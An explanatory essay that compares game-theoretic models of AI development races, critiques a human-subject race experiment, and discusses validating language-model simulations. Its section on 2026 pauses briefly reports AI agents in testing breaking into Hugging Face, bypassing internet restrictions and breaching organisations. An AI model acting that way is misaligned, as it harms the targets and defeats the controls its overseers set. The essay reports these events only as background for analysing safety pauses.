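where β determines how much the difference in payoffs matters. With β = 0.1, the probability is 73 per cent if the other developer earns 10 more and 27 per cent if it earns 10 less. Once in a while a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates the population. Unlike Schelling's line, the model is simple enough to solve largely with algebra.

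### Two thresholds

In a short race the prize dwarfs b and c, so they can be ignored. Take as the unit what each of two safe developers earns per round, which is B/(2W). The payoffs are then:

| Developer | Rival | Payoff | With s = 1.5, p = 0.5 | With s = 1.5, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2s(1 − p) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | s(1 − p) | 0.75 | 0.45 |

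Developers do better if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 > s(1 − p), that is, when

p > 1 − 1/s.

For a speed advantage of 1.5, this threshold is 0.33.

Imitation has a different threshold. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer earns ½ on average and an unsafe one earns 3s(1 − p)/2. Safety therefore has the advantage only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

which is 0.78 for the same speed advantage. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe development spreads although every developer would be better off if all of them were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulating there. Above 0.78, developers settle on safety anyway. Below 0.33, they settle on speed, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would reduce welfare.

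The conditional strategy does not change either threshold in a short race, because a conditional developer starts cutting corners one round after its unsafe rival, and that delay is enough to lose the prize. Adding competitors raises the upper threshold, from 0.78 to 0.94 with five teams, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

### Payoffs, imitation and welfare

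Some of this follows from the payoffs alone. When p is 0.5, a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe developers earn less than two safe ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so developers who calculated carefully would choose to be unsafe, just as imitators do.

When p is 0.7, a developer facing a safe rival does best to be safe too, earning 1 rather than 0.9. This holds whenever p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Unsafe development still spreads at 0.7, but only because developers copy whoever earns most in a mixed population, where unsafe developers average 0.675 and safe ones 0.5. The case for regulation when p is between 0.67 and 0.78 therefore depends on the imitation rule. If developers instead reason about what their rivals will do, a promise to be safe may be enough, provided each believes the others will keep it, because no developer gains by breaking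 it alone.

The warning against regulating at low risk also follows from the payoffs, but it depends on Han and colleagues' choice to average a developer's earnings over the rounds of a race. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it in fewer rounds, so their average is higher. Averaging makes sense if a developer can go straight on to another race of equal value, but it is harder to defend for a prize that developers can win only once. If we count earnings per race instead, two unsafe developers share the same prize but might lose it, so safety is better for them at any risk above zero, unless arriving early has a value of its own. Unsafe development would still spread up to a risk of 0.67.

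"Welfare" in the model also means the developers' earnings and nobody else's. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders ten times what a safe developer earns. With s = 1.5, unsafe development is then better overall only if 1.5(1 − p) − 10p > 1, which requires p to be below about 4 per cent instead of 33. (Outsiders may also gain from having AI sooner, which would push the figure back up.)

Han and colleagues checked what happens when a disaster also hurts the rival developer, and found that the thresholds for short races did not change. This result was almost guaranteed, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster.

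In very long races the advice is sometimes reversed. The prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care about income from each round. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, two safe developers earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, which is more if p is below 0.5. But according to the published formulas, conditional developers have the advantage over unsafe ones once p exceeds 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should promote risk-taking when p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

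Those formulas seem to leave the risk of disaster out of the payoff of a conditional developer with an unsafe rival, even though that developer cuts corners in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.5 and the gap would close. A gap remains when monitoring is strong. With a 50 per cent chance of detection in each round, for example, developers who are always safe have the advantage at any level of risk, even below 0.33, where an unsafe pair would earn more. The advice in that case is to monitor less, again based only on the developers' earnings.

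### What the teams know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that teams choose their best replies to one another. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first AI, and that AI causes a disaster with probability one minus the team's safety. If a rival builds the first AI without a disaster, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

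If μ is large, differences in skill matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous because teams can discover that they are close in capability. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows, because care lowers its score. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to compete. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity e = 1, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is always safest. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends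 on enmity and capability.

More teams usually increase the risk of disaster, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

All this assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace certainty with a probability. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

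1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as in the earlier model.

When capabilities are public, states that find they are close cut back on safety, but states that find they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that even a small lead is worth a lot. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous than keeping them private in highly decisive races, and safer in others.

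### Two countries and one shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written at RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks that need thinking. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one-half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

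A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost c. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less, they are in a *coordination game*, where each prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it.

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16, and each country expects 60 when both keep to the baseline. With c = 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, so cooperation fails. With c = 30, it expects 46, so cooperation can last. But even with c = 30, a country that believes its rival is accelerating will accelerate too, because it then expects 30 instead of 14. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, meaning ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

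In a repeated version of the model, the race runs over many rounds, and AGI may arrive by chance in any of them. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to come soon and a steady pace brings greater benefits in the meantime. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats, but this works only if they can detect cheating.

The model is meant to be "mathematically neutral", but only its algebra is neutral. Abraham and colleagues list several assumptions that could change the game. One is that the danger is no greater when both countries accelerate than when one does. Suppose instead that the loss from this danger doubles from 30 to 60 when both accelerate. A country whose rival accelerates would then expect 0 if it also accelerates and 14 if it does not, so the baseline would be better whatever the rival does, and the countries would no longer need verification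 to stay safe.

The result also depends on how the countries choose. With a single cost of 30 again, the baseline earns 37 on average in an evenly mixed population and acceleration earns 38. If the countries imitated success, as the developers in Han and colleagues' model do, this would slightly favour acceleration, although both countries would be better off if neither accelerated.

### Resources and the number of firms

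In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe when it does.

In the model, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI is positive, even allowing for the danger, until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

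Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also raises the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is above the critical number, but can lower the risk when there are fewer, because firms then have room to spend on safety as well as speed. A government that restricts computing power to slow everyone down could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, commitments to caution or a careful public project help in some circumstances.

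### Comparing the advice

| Model | More competitors | More information | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Unsafe development spreads at higher levels of risk | Covers only the detection of unsafe conduct | Helps in the dilemma zone and can do harm outside it |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Raise the risk, with one exception | Ignorance of capabilities is safest | No regulator, but mergers, trust and agreements reduce risk |
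| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries only | Checking a rival's conduct helps cooperation last | Agreements can hold if the danger is great enough and both sides can verify them |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Raise the risk | A believable commitment to caution slows rivals | Mergers, limits on resources or a public project can help, depending on the market |

The apparently conflicting entries in the information column concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues worry about knowledge of a rival's capability, while Abraham and colleagues want knowledge of its conduct. An inspector could confirm that a laboratory had completed its safety tests without disclosing how close it was to finishing its system. Conduct and capability could be hard to separate in practice, since test results reveal a good deal about what a system can do.

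Disagreements like these are a way to explore structural uncertainty. The warning about more competitors is the most robust, since it holds in all three models that vary the number of teams and does not depend on the imitation rule. In Han and colleagues' short race, payoffs alone make it worthwhile to be the only unsafe team up to a risk of 1 − 1/(5s), or 0.87, with five teams, compared with 0.67 with two. Armstrong and colleagues' exception requires both secrecy and a technology in which skill matters far more than skimping on safety.

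It also seems safe to say that the danger falls if developers gain less by cutting corners, since this makes unsafe choices less attractive in each of the first three models. Reducing the prize is less reliable. This reduces the danger in RAND's model, where the gap between A and B matters, but in Han and colleagues' short race the size of the prize cancels out as long as it remains much larger than everything else.

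Other conclusions each depend on one or two assumptions. The advice on whether to publish capabilities depends on how decisive small leads are, and the advice on whether to restrict resources depends on the number of firms. The advice to leave low-risk races alone depends on whose losses are counted and on averaging over rounds.

As with segregation, agreement among these models is limited evidence because they share assumptions that may be false. In all four, precautions slow a developer down and coming first brings a reward. Abraham and colleagues concede that coming second might be better, or that accidents caused by haste might provoke a backlash that slows development. Han and colleagues say they left out the possibility that discovering unsafe conduct lengthens the race. Their assumption that any developer may race any other is easier to vary, and *Artificial Intelligence Development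 Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) does so by placing developers on networks where some are much better connected than others.

### Evidence for a race model

Han and colleagues describe their model as directly useful for policymakers. It is useful as theoretical exploration, since anyone who favours regulation can see which risks and speeds their argument depends on. Advice about an actual race is a prediction, so it requires evidence about that race.

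Some inputs are measurable in principle. Developers know how many weeks their safety tests take, so a researcher with access to their records could estimate s. The risk of disaster is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a series of comparable disasters to count, and a survey of experts would measure their opinions rather than the risk itself.

Researchers can also test behaviour by checking whether a company's rivals shorten their tests when it releases a surprisingly strong system. This is a reasonable natural experiment because the timing of the surprise has little to do with the rivals' own safety problems. Laboratory experiments help too, though Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that people's choices followed their rival's moves and their own position in the race more closely than the level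 of risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss a historical race, the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. They attribute the project's preference for speed partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The case illustrates how a mistaken belief about a rival can increase danger, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens, since they chose it as a fitting example.

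### The pauses and the accord of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). OpenAI paused training again in September (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

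These events count against treating developers' speed as a one-time choice. They fit better with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms can change speed, or stop, at any moment. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety level that itself rises over time. Equally capable firms both pause when they are slightly above the safety level and both race when they are far above it. Patience and faster progress on safety favour pausing. But in one version of the model, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop.

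The pauses also seem to contradict *The Suicide Region*, in which Tan predicts that "warning shots" (disasters short of catastrophe) will not deter acceleration. But he is writing about the United States and China, and OpenAI's first pause was short. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks with full precautions and 67 without. A two-week pause reduces the speed advantage of skipping precautions from 1.5 to about 1.46, and removing that advantage would take 33 weeks of pauses.

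Each of the two companies might have paused even if the other had carried on, because both had incidents of their own. The Anadolu Agency described Anthropic's in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The pauses could also have been a response to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and when they cannot monitor one another well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. Similar accidents at about the same time are a confounder, like the sunny roofs on streets with many batteries.

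On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, September 2026). Whether a voluntary promise can work depends on which game the companies are playing. In the example with two countries, a country that breaks its promise gains 6 when the shared cost is 10 and loses 14 when it is 30. If the companies keep to the accord, they may be in the second situation, or the accord may require little that they weren't already doing. An auditor's reports would be more informative than compliance alone, particularly if they covered changes that required the companies to give something up.

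*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a calibrated race model to the accord. It separates the effects of impatience, the danger each developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. This helps show which effect matters most if the model is right, but calibrating a model cannot show that its structure is right.

A few events cannot determine even the model's parameter values. In Han and colleagues' short race, a developer that expects its rival to be safe will be safe too only if it believes that the risk, p, exceeds 1 − 1/(2s). If it is safe, its estimate of p must therefore be above 58 per cent when s is 1.2 and above 83 per cent when s is 3, so one observation cannot determine both s and the estimate. Few executives would put the risk that high, so those who do take precautions probably have reasons that the model omits, such as customers, lawsuits or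 conscience.

Outcomes would be little better as evidence of the risk. Suppose six unsafe developers each had the same independent probability p of causing a disaster, and all finished their races without one. If p were 0.39, this would happen about one time in twenty, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, the record would therefore be compatible with any risk from zero to 39 per cent. For a speed advantage of 1.5, Han and colleagues would regulate developers at some risks in that range and leave them alone at others.

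## An AI race model tested on human players

Researchers can't rerun the competition between AI companies, but they can stage small races between volunteers. Fernández Domingos and Han ran such races online in an experiment published in July 2026. Pairs of strangers played the roles of two companies competing for "technological supremacy", with payoffs taken from the race model of Han and colleagues.

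### The rules of the game

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The players also earn points in every round:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These figures come from dividing four points between the players in proportion to their speed, then subtracting one point from a safe player's share for precautions. For example, a safe player with an unsafe rival gets 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 points.

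The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average length is nine rounds. The instructions gave participants an average of ten. Fernández Domingos and Han found the error while analysing the data and doubt that it mattered. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

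Unsafe choices also build up a risk of a "setback", which wipes out everything the player has earned in the race. The probability of a setback is

q = r × (unsafe rounds)/(all rounds)

where r is the maximum risk. If r is 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. Only a player who wins or ties faces this risk. A player who finishes behind keeps the points from the rounds, however many unsafe choices they made.

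Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Nothing else in the rules changed.

### The best reply at each level of risk

Suppose first that each player picks one action and keeps to it. Over nine rounds, two safe players each expect 50 points from the prize and nine from the rounds, which makes 59. An unsafe player with a safe rival wins 100 points and earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 from the rounds, but keeps the total only with probability 1 − r. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

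| Player | Rival | Expected points | r = 10% | r = 60% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 121.6(1 − r) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 68(1 − r) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Unsafe earns more points than Safe against a safe rival if r is below 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51 per cent, and against an unsafe rival if r is below about 92 per cent. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a player should therefore choose Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent the best reply is to match the rival, so the game is a coordination game. At 90 per cent, however, matching an unsafe rival earns only slightly more than playing Safe, 6.8 points instead of 5.4.

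Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once r exceeds 13 per cent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 13 and 51 per cent. The experiment tested three levels of r, none of them in that range.

Players can do better by varying their choices. A single unsafe round is enough to overtake a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with r at 90 per cent, this carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and gives an expected score of 0.9 × 110.4, or about 99 points, compared with 59 from staying safe. Losing on purpose can also improve a player's score. Against an always-unsafe rival, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, faces no risk and collects 16.6 points. Always choosing Unsafe against the same rival would give an expected 6.8 points at the highest risk and 27.2 at the middle one, so losing on purpose is better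 only in the first case.

The evolutionary model in the paper therefore includes four strategies. Two are always safe and always unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move, and differ only in whether they open with Safe or Unsafe. Strategies spread by imitation, as in the model of Han and colleagues. Fernández Domingos and Han take as their reference setting a strong tendency to imitate success (β = 2) and a low rate of *mutation*, the probability that a player tries a strategy at random (2 per cent). Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study of language models in the same game, give the amount of unsafe play that the model predicts at this setting. Here it is beside what people did from the second round on:

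| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe choices | Participants' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicts that unsafe play barely changes between 10 and 60 per cent risk, then drops sharply. In the experiment, the only visible difference is between 10 per cent and the other risk levels. The prediction for 60 per cent is also fragile, because the model switches to safe play at about that level.

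### The planned comparison and the later one

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data. They expected more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis.

A result that is not significant can hide a real effect. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent interval from about five points less unsafe play at the higher risk to about six points more. The true interval is somewhat wider, because the two members of a pair influence each other. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a small deterrent effect, but not a fall of 96 points.

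The risk people took by playing unsafe was not trivial, at least on paper. A winner who played unsafe at the average rate in the 90 per cent group had about a 51 per cent chance of losing everything, compared with 33 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

The 10 per cent treatment was not in the original plan. The researchers added it after seeing that many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival, which their original model had not predicted. Their revised model implied that differences would be clearer at a lower risk. Unsafe play was indeed about eight points higher there, and simple tests found the difference significant. (The caption to one of the paper's figures states it the wrong way round.)

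This evidence is weaker than it looks. The simple tests treat the two players in a pair as independent. When the researchers accounted for pairs and for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant. They also ran the treatments on different dates, with the 60 per cent group in June and July 2024, the 90 per cent group in August and October, and the 10 per cent group from November. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Nationality did not significantly predict unsafe play, but other things may also have differed between the dates. Randomly assigning people to the three treatments within the same sessions would have removed most of this doubt.

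The analysis covers 338 of the 471 people recruited. Most of the others ran out of time at some stage, and 27 failed a test of the rules five times.

### Rivals' moves and falling behind

After these disappointing results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not preregistered. They used a regression to relate each choice after the first round to what had happened before it.

The clearest pattern is that players choose Unsafe more often when their rival chose it on the previous move. In a version of the regression without interactions, the odds of choosing Unsafe are about 2.4 times as high in that case. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this means a probability of about 70 per cent. Pham and colleagues refitted the full regression to the public data and got almost identical coefficients. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it uses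 the same data, and Fernández Domingos and Han are among Pham's co-authors.

The pattern could arise even if a rival's unsafe move doesn't cause the next one. Two players may both be choosing Unsafe because of something that happened three rounds ago, or because both like taking risks in games. The preregistered mixed-effects analysis lets the general level of unsafe play vary between pairs. In that analysis, the association with the rival's last move is less than half as strong as in the comparable regression and just misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern therefore seems to reflect differences between pairs.

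The evidence about race position is even weaker, although the paper is titled *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. In the version without interactions, players who were further ahead were slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe. This may be because people inclined to play unsafe get ahead by doing so, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. In the most detailed version, being ahead goes with less unsafe play if both players have just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). But the coefficients imply that being ahead goes with more unsafe play for a player whose own last move was Unsafe. "Drives" is too strong, because Fernández Domingos and Han accept in their limitations section that none of these associations isolates the effect of one round on the next.

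They suggest that players who are behind choose Unsafe because they fear losing ground and hope to catch up. The rules provide another reason. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose faces no such risk, and choosing Unsafe against a safe rival earns 2.4 points instead of 1. Such a player should choose Unsafe even with no hope of catching up. If this is why people chose Unsafe, the conclusion about fear is an artefact of the setback rule, which differs from an actual race, where a laboratory that is behind can still cause an accident.

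### Fitting the model afterwards

The evolutionary model comes much closer to people's choices with different settings. Fernández Domingos and Han raised the mutation rate to 5 per cent and found that the best fit came with very weak selection, β = 0.01. Selection is weak when differences in payoff hardly affect which strategy a player copies. With β = 2, a strategy that earns 50 points more is practically certain to be copied when a player compares the two. With β = 0.01 the probability is

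1/(1 + exp(−0.01 × 50)) ≈ 62 per cent.

The fitted model captures the broad pattern, with more unsafe play at 10 per cent risk and little difference between the higher risks. Some of this fit could be achieved without any account of strategy. If payoffs had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common on average, and exactly half of all choices would be unsafe at every level of risk, because swapping Safe and Unsafe turns each strategy into another of the four. Weak selection and high mutation push the model towards that 50 per cent, which is close to what people did. A forecast of 58 per cent for all three treatments, with no strategies in it, would be wrong by six points at most. The fitted model needs to improve on that forecast before anyone credits its account of strategy, just as the Anasazi model had to improve on a count of the valley's food.

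The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) surveys the arguments about whether it matters that a theory was fitted to the evidence. One argument, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, is that evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. The prediction from the reference setting could easily have failed, and it did. The fitted version faced a less severe test, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing that people responded to their rivals, and chose the value of β because it matched three observed frequencies. A wrong model fitted in the same way might well have matched them too.

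Some philosophers deny that the order of events matters in itself. Colin Howson gives the example of drawing tickets from an urn and using the draws to estimate the share of black ones. The estimate is built to fit the data, but the data still support it very well because we already have good reason to think that the draws are random. On John Worrall's account, data that fix the value of a free parameter support the resulting version of a theory only if something else supports the theory's core. So the experiment shows that β is about 0.01 *if* people's strategies spread in the way the model describes.

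The experiment offers little support for that condition. Each participant played one race against one rival and never saw how other pairs were doing, so nobody could copy a more successful stranger's strategy. Participants may have learned their habits in similar situations before, but the experiment did not observe that learning. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, warn against comparing average behaviour in an experiment with a simulation without also comparing the underlying dynamics.

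There is some independent evidence for a high mutation rate. In the experiments reported in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, players often switched away from a strategy that all their neighbours were also using. But noise does not always explain human play well. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026) simulates a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, and a high mutation rate made the simulation match human behaviour less closely.

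A better test would be to keep β at 0.01 and mutation at 5 per cent, and publish the model's prediction for a maximum risk of 30 per cent before recruiting new participants. It would be better still to predict something that a flat forecast cannot, such as how often a player returns to Safe after the rival does.

### The advice to reduce competitive pressure

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, not only on the risks to individual developers. They suggest monitoring, transparency and credible commitments to safety.

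The experiment never varied competitive pressure. Every participant had one rival, the same prize and the same advantage from choosing Unsafe. The paper acknowledges this in its limitations section, but its abstract says the findings suggest the advice. The reasoning seems to be that risk made little difference, so competition must matter instead, but that doesn't follow. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often with no prize for coming first, because Unsafe earns more points in every round. They may also have been bored, or curious to see a setback.

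The advice is a reasonable hypothesis, and the best case for it draws on other research. Fernández Domingos and Han cite contest experiments in which people often took more risks when the winner received a larger share of the reward. If unsafe moves also provoke unsafe replies, preventing a few early ones could prevent many later ones.

"Reducing competitive pressure" could also mean several different policies, which need not have the same effect even in this game. Suppose the organisers cut the prize from 100 points to 20, and players keep to one action as before. A race becomes easier to escape, because Safe becomes the better reply to an unsafe rival at a maximum risk of 81 per cent instead of 92. But it also becomes slightly harder to stay out of a race. A winner who suffers a setback has less to lose, so Unsafe remains the better reply to a safe rival up to a maximum risk of 54 per cent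 instead of 51.

The effect of removing a competitor is not straightforward either. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms meant more danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds the opposite in a model where everyone is destroyed if activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger there requires at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the other model, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions. This disagreement weakens the earlier impression that race models agree about the effect of the number of competitors.

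The data do support the narrower conclusion that, among these online participants, unsafe choices remained common at every level of private risk, and that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent had little or no effect on how often people made them. People were also more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, though the experiment cannot separate the possible reasons. These results cast doubt on any race model that assumes players respond sharply to risk.

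To apply that conclusion to companies or governments, an analyst would have to justify several further steps. Participants decided alone, within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake, whereas a company's decision passes through engineers, lawyers and directors, some of whom could go to prison. Participants could see their exact risk on the screen in every round, but developers' estimates of their own risk differ by orders of magnitude. A setback in the game harms only the winner, so the experiment did not test how people behave when their carelessness endangers others. Participants also could not talk to their rival, sign an agreement or call in an inspector, which are the measures the advice recommends.

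### An experiment on competition itself

A modest change to the game would test the advice directly. Set the maximum risk at 40 per cent for everyone, and let a setback strike any player, whether ahead or behind. Then assign pairs at random to one of two rules. Under one, the leader takes the 100 points. Under the other, each player gets 50 whatever the finishing order. The total prize is the same, but under the equal rule there is nothing to gain from finishing first. For players who keep to one action, the expected points are:

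| Prize rule | Rival | Playing Safe | Playing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader takes all | Safe | 59 | 73 |
| Leader takes all | Unsafe | 5.4 | 40.8 |
| Equal shares | Safe | 59 | 43 |
| Equal shares | Unsafe | 55.4 | 40.8 |

When the leader takes all, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whether the rival plays Safe or Unsafe, although both players would do better if both played Safe. With equal shares, Safe always gives the higher payoff. If the two groups played Unsafe about equally often, the advice would lose much of its support. A large difference would be good evidence that the reward for coming first makes people less careful.

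The test need not be expensive. In the original experiment, participants' rates of unsafe play had a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between rules, researchers would need about 90 people under each rule if partners played independently, or about 90 pairs under each rule if partners always played alike.

Two more groups would be worth adding. In one, three companies would compete for the prize, to see whether an extra rival makes people more or less reckless. In the other, each participant would face a rival whose moves were drawn at random beforehand, and would know this. Because the rival's unsafe moves could not be a response to the participant's own, any change in the participant's behaviour after them would be an effect of those moves. But someone who knows that the rival cannot react has no reason to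 punish or reassure it, so this group would measure only part of what happens between two people.

If the effect of the prize rule held up, the researchers could repeat the comparison with teams of managers from technology companies, who would have to agree on each move. They could also let some teams negotiate a safety agreement and pay for an inspector. The experiment would still be a game, but it would at least include the policy the researchers recommend.

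## AI races played by language models

Testing a prize rule on volunteers takes a few hundred people and money for their winnings. A large language model can play the same race hundreds of times in an afternoon and explain every move as a chief executive might. Researchers have therefore started to use language models as players, and some hope to learn from them what people or companies would do.

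Suppose a modeller tells a language model, "You run an AI company, and your rival has just released a better system," and the model replies that the board wants to shorten the safety tests. Language models learn to produce likely text, and people have written a great deal about companies that cut corners under pressure, so this plausible reply is good evidence of how people *describe* such companies. To learn whether companies behave this way, somebody has to compare the simulation with what companies have done.

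### Judging agents by how they sound

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, looked for such comparisons in 35 studies where language-model agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. They recorded the main method each study used to validate its model. Some studies had more than one:

| Main method | Studies |
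|---|---|
| Comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 |
| Judgement by people or by other language models | 12 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 |
| Comparison with other models | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

Fifteen studies used only subjective checks, and 22 relied mainly on them. (One person classified all the studies, so another reader might get slightly different counts.)

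In a typical subjective check, raters judge whether a conversation between agents is believable. Sometimes the rater is a language model, and Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that such models favour their own output. When researchers compared simulated conversations directly with human ones, the simulated ones were longer, more polite and more articulate. Even a perfect match in style would be little evidence that a simulation can answer most of the questions these simulations address, such as how a change to a news feed affects what people share.

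A less obvious weakness of comparing simulations with known patterns is that the language model may have already learned those patterns in training. Any large language model has probably learned from many summaries of Schelling's segregation model, so if simulated residents sort themselves into separate blocks, they may be reproducing what those summaries describe. Larooij and Törnberg call this *data leakage*. It is a serious problem for simulations of AI races, because language models have also learned from decades of writing about arms races and, more recently, about the AI race itself.

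Most of the 35 studies reported a single run, although the same prompt can produce different answers. Cost is part of the reason. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation in which 100 agents each have ten interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the language model. At OpenAI's prices in June 2025, one run cost $5 with the cheapest model and $100 with a better one. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs. They estimate that this would cost half a million dollars with the better model, but 1,000 runs at $100 each cost $100,000. That would still be too much for many researchers, but a nine-round race between two players needs only 18 calls.

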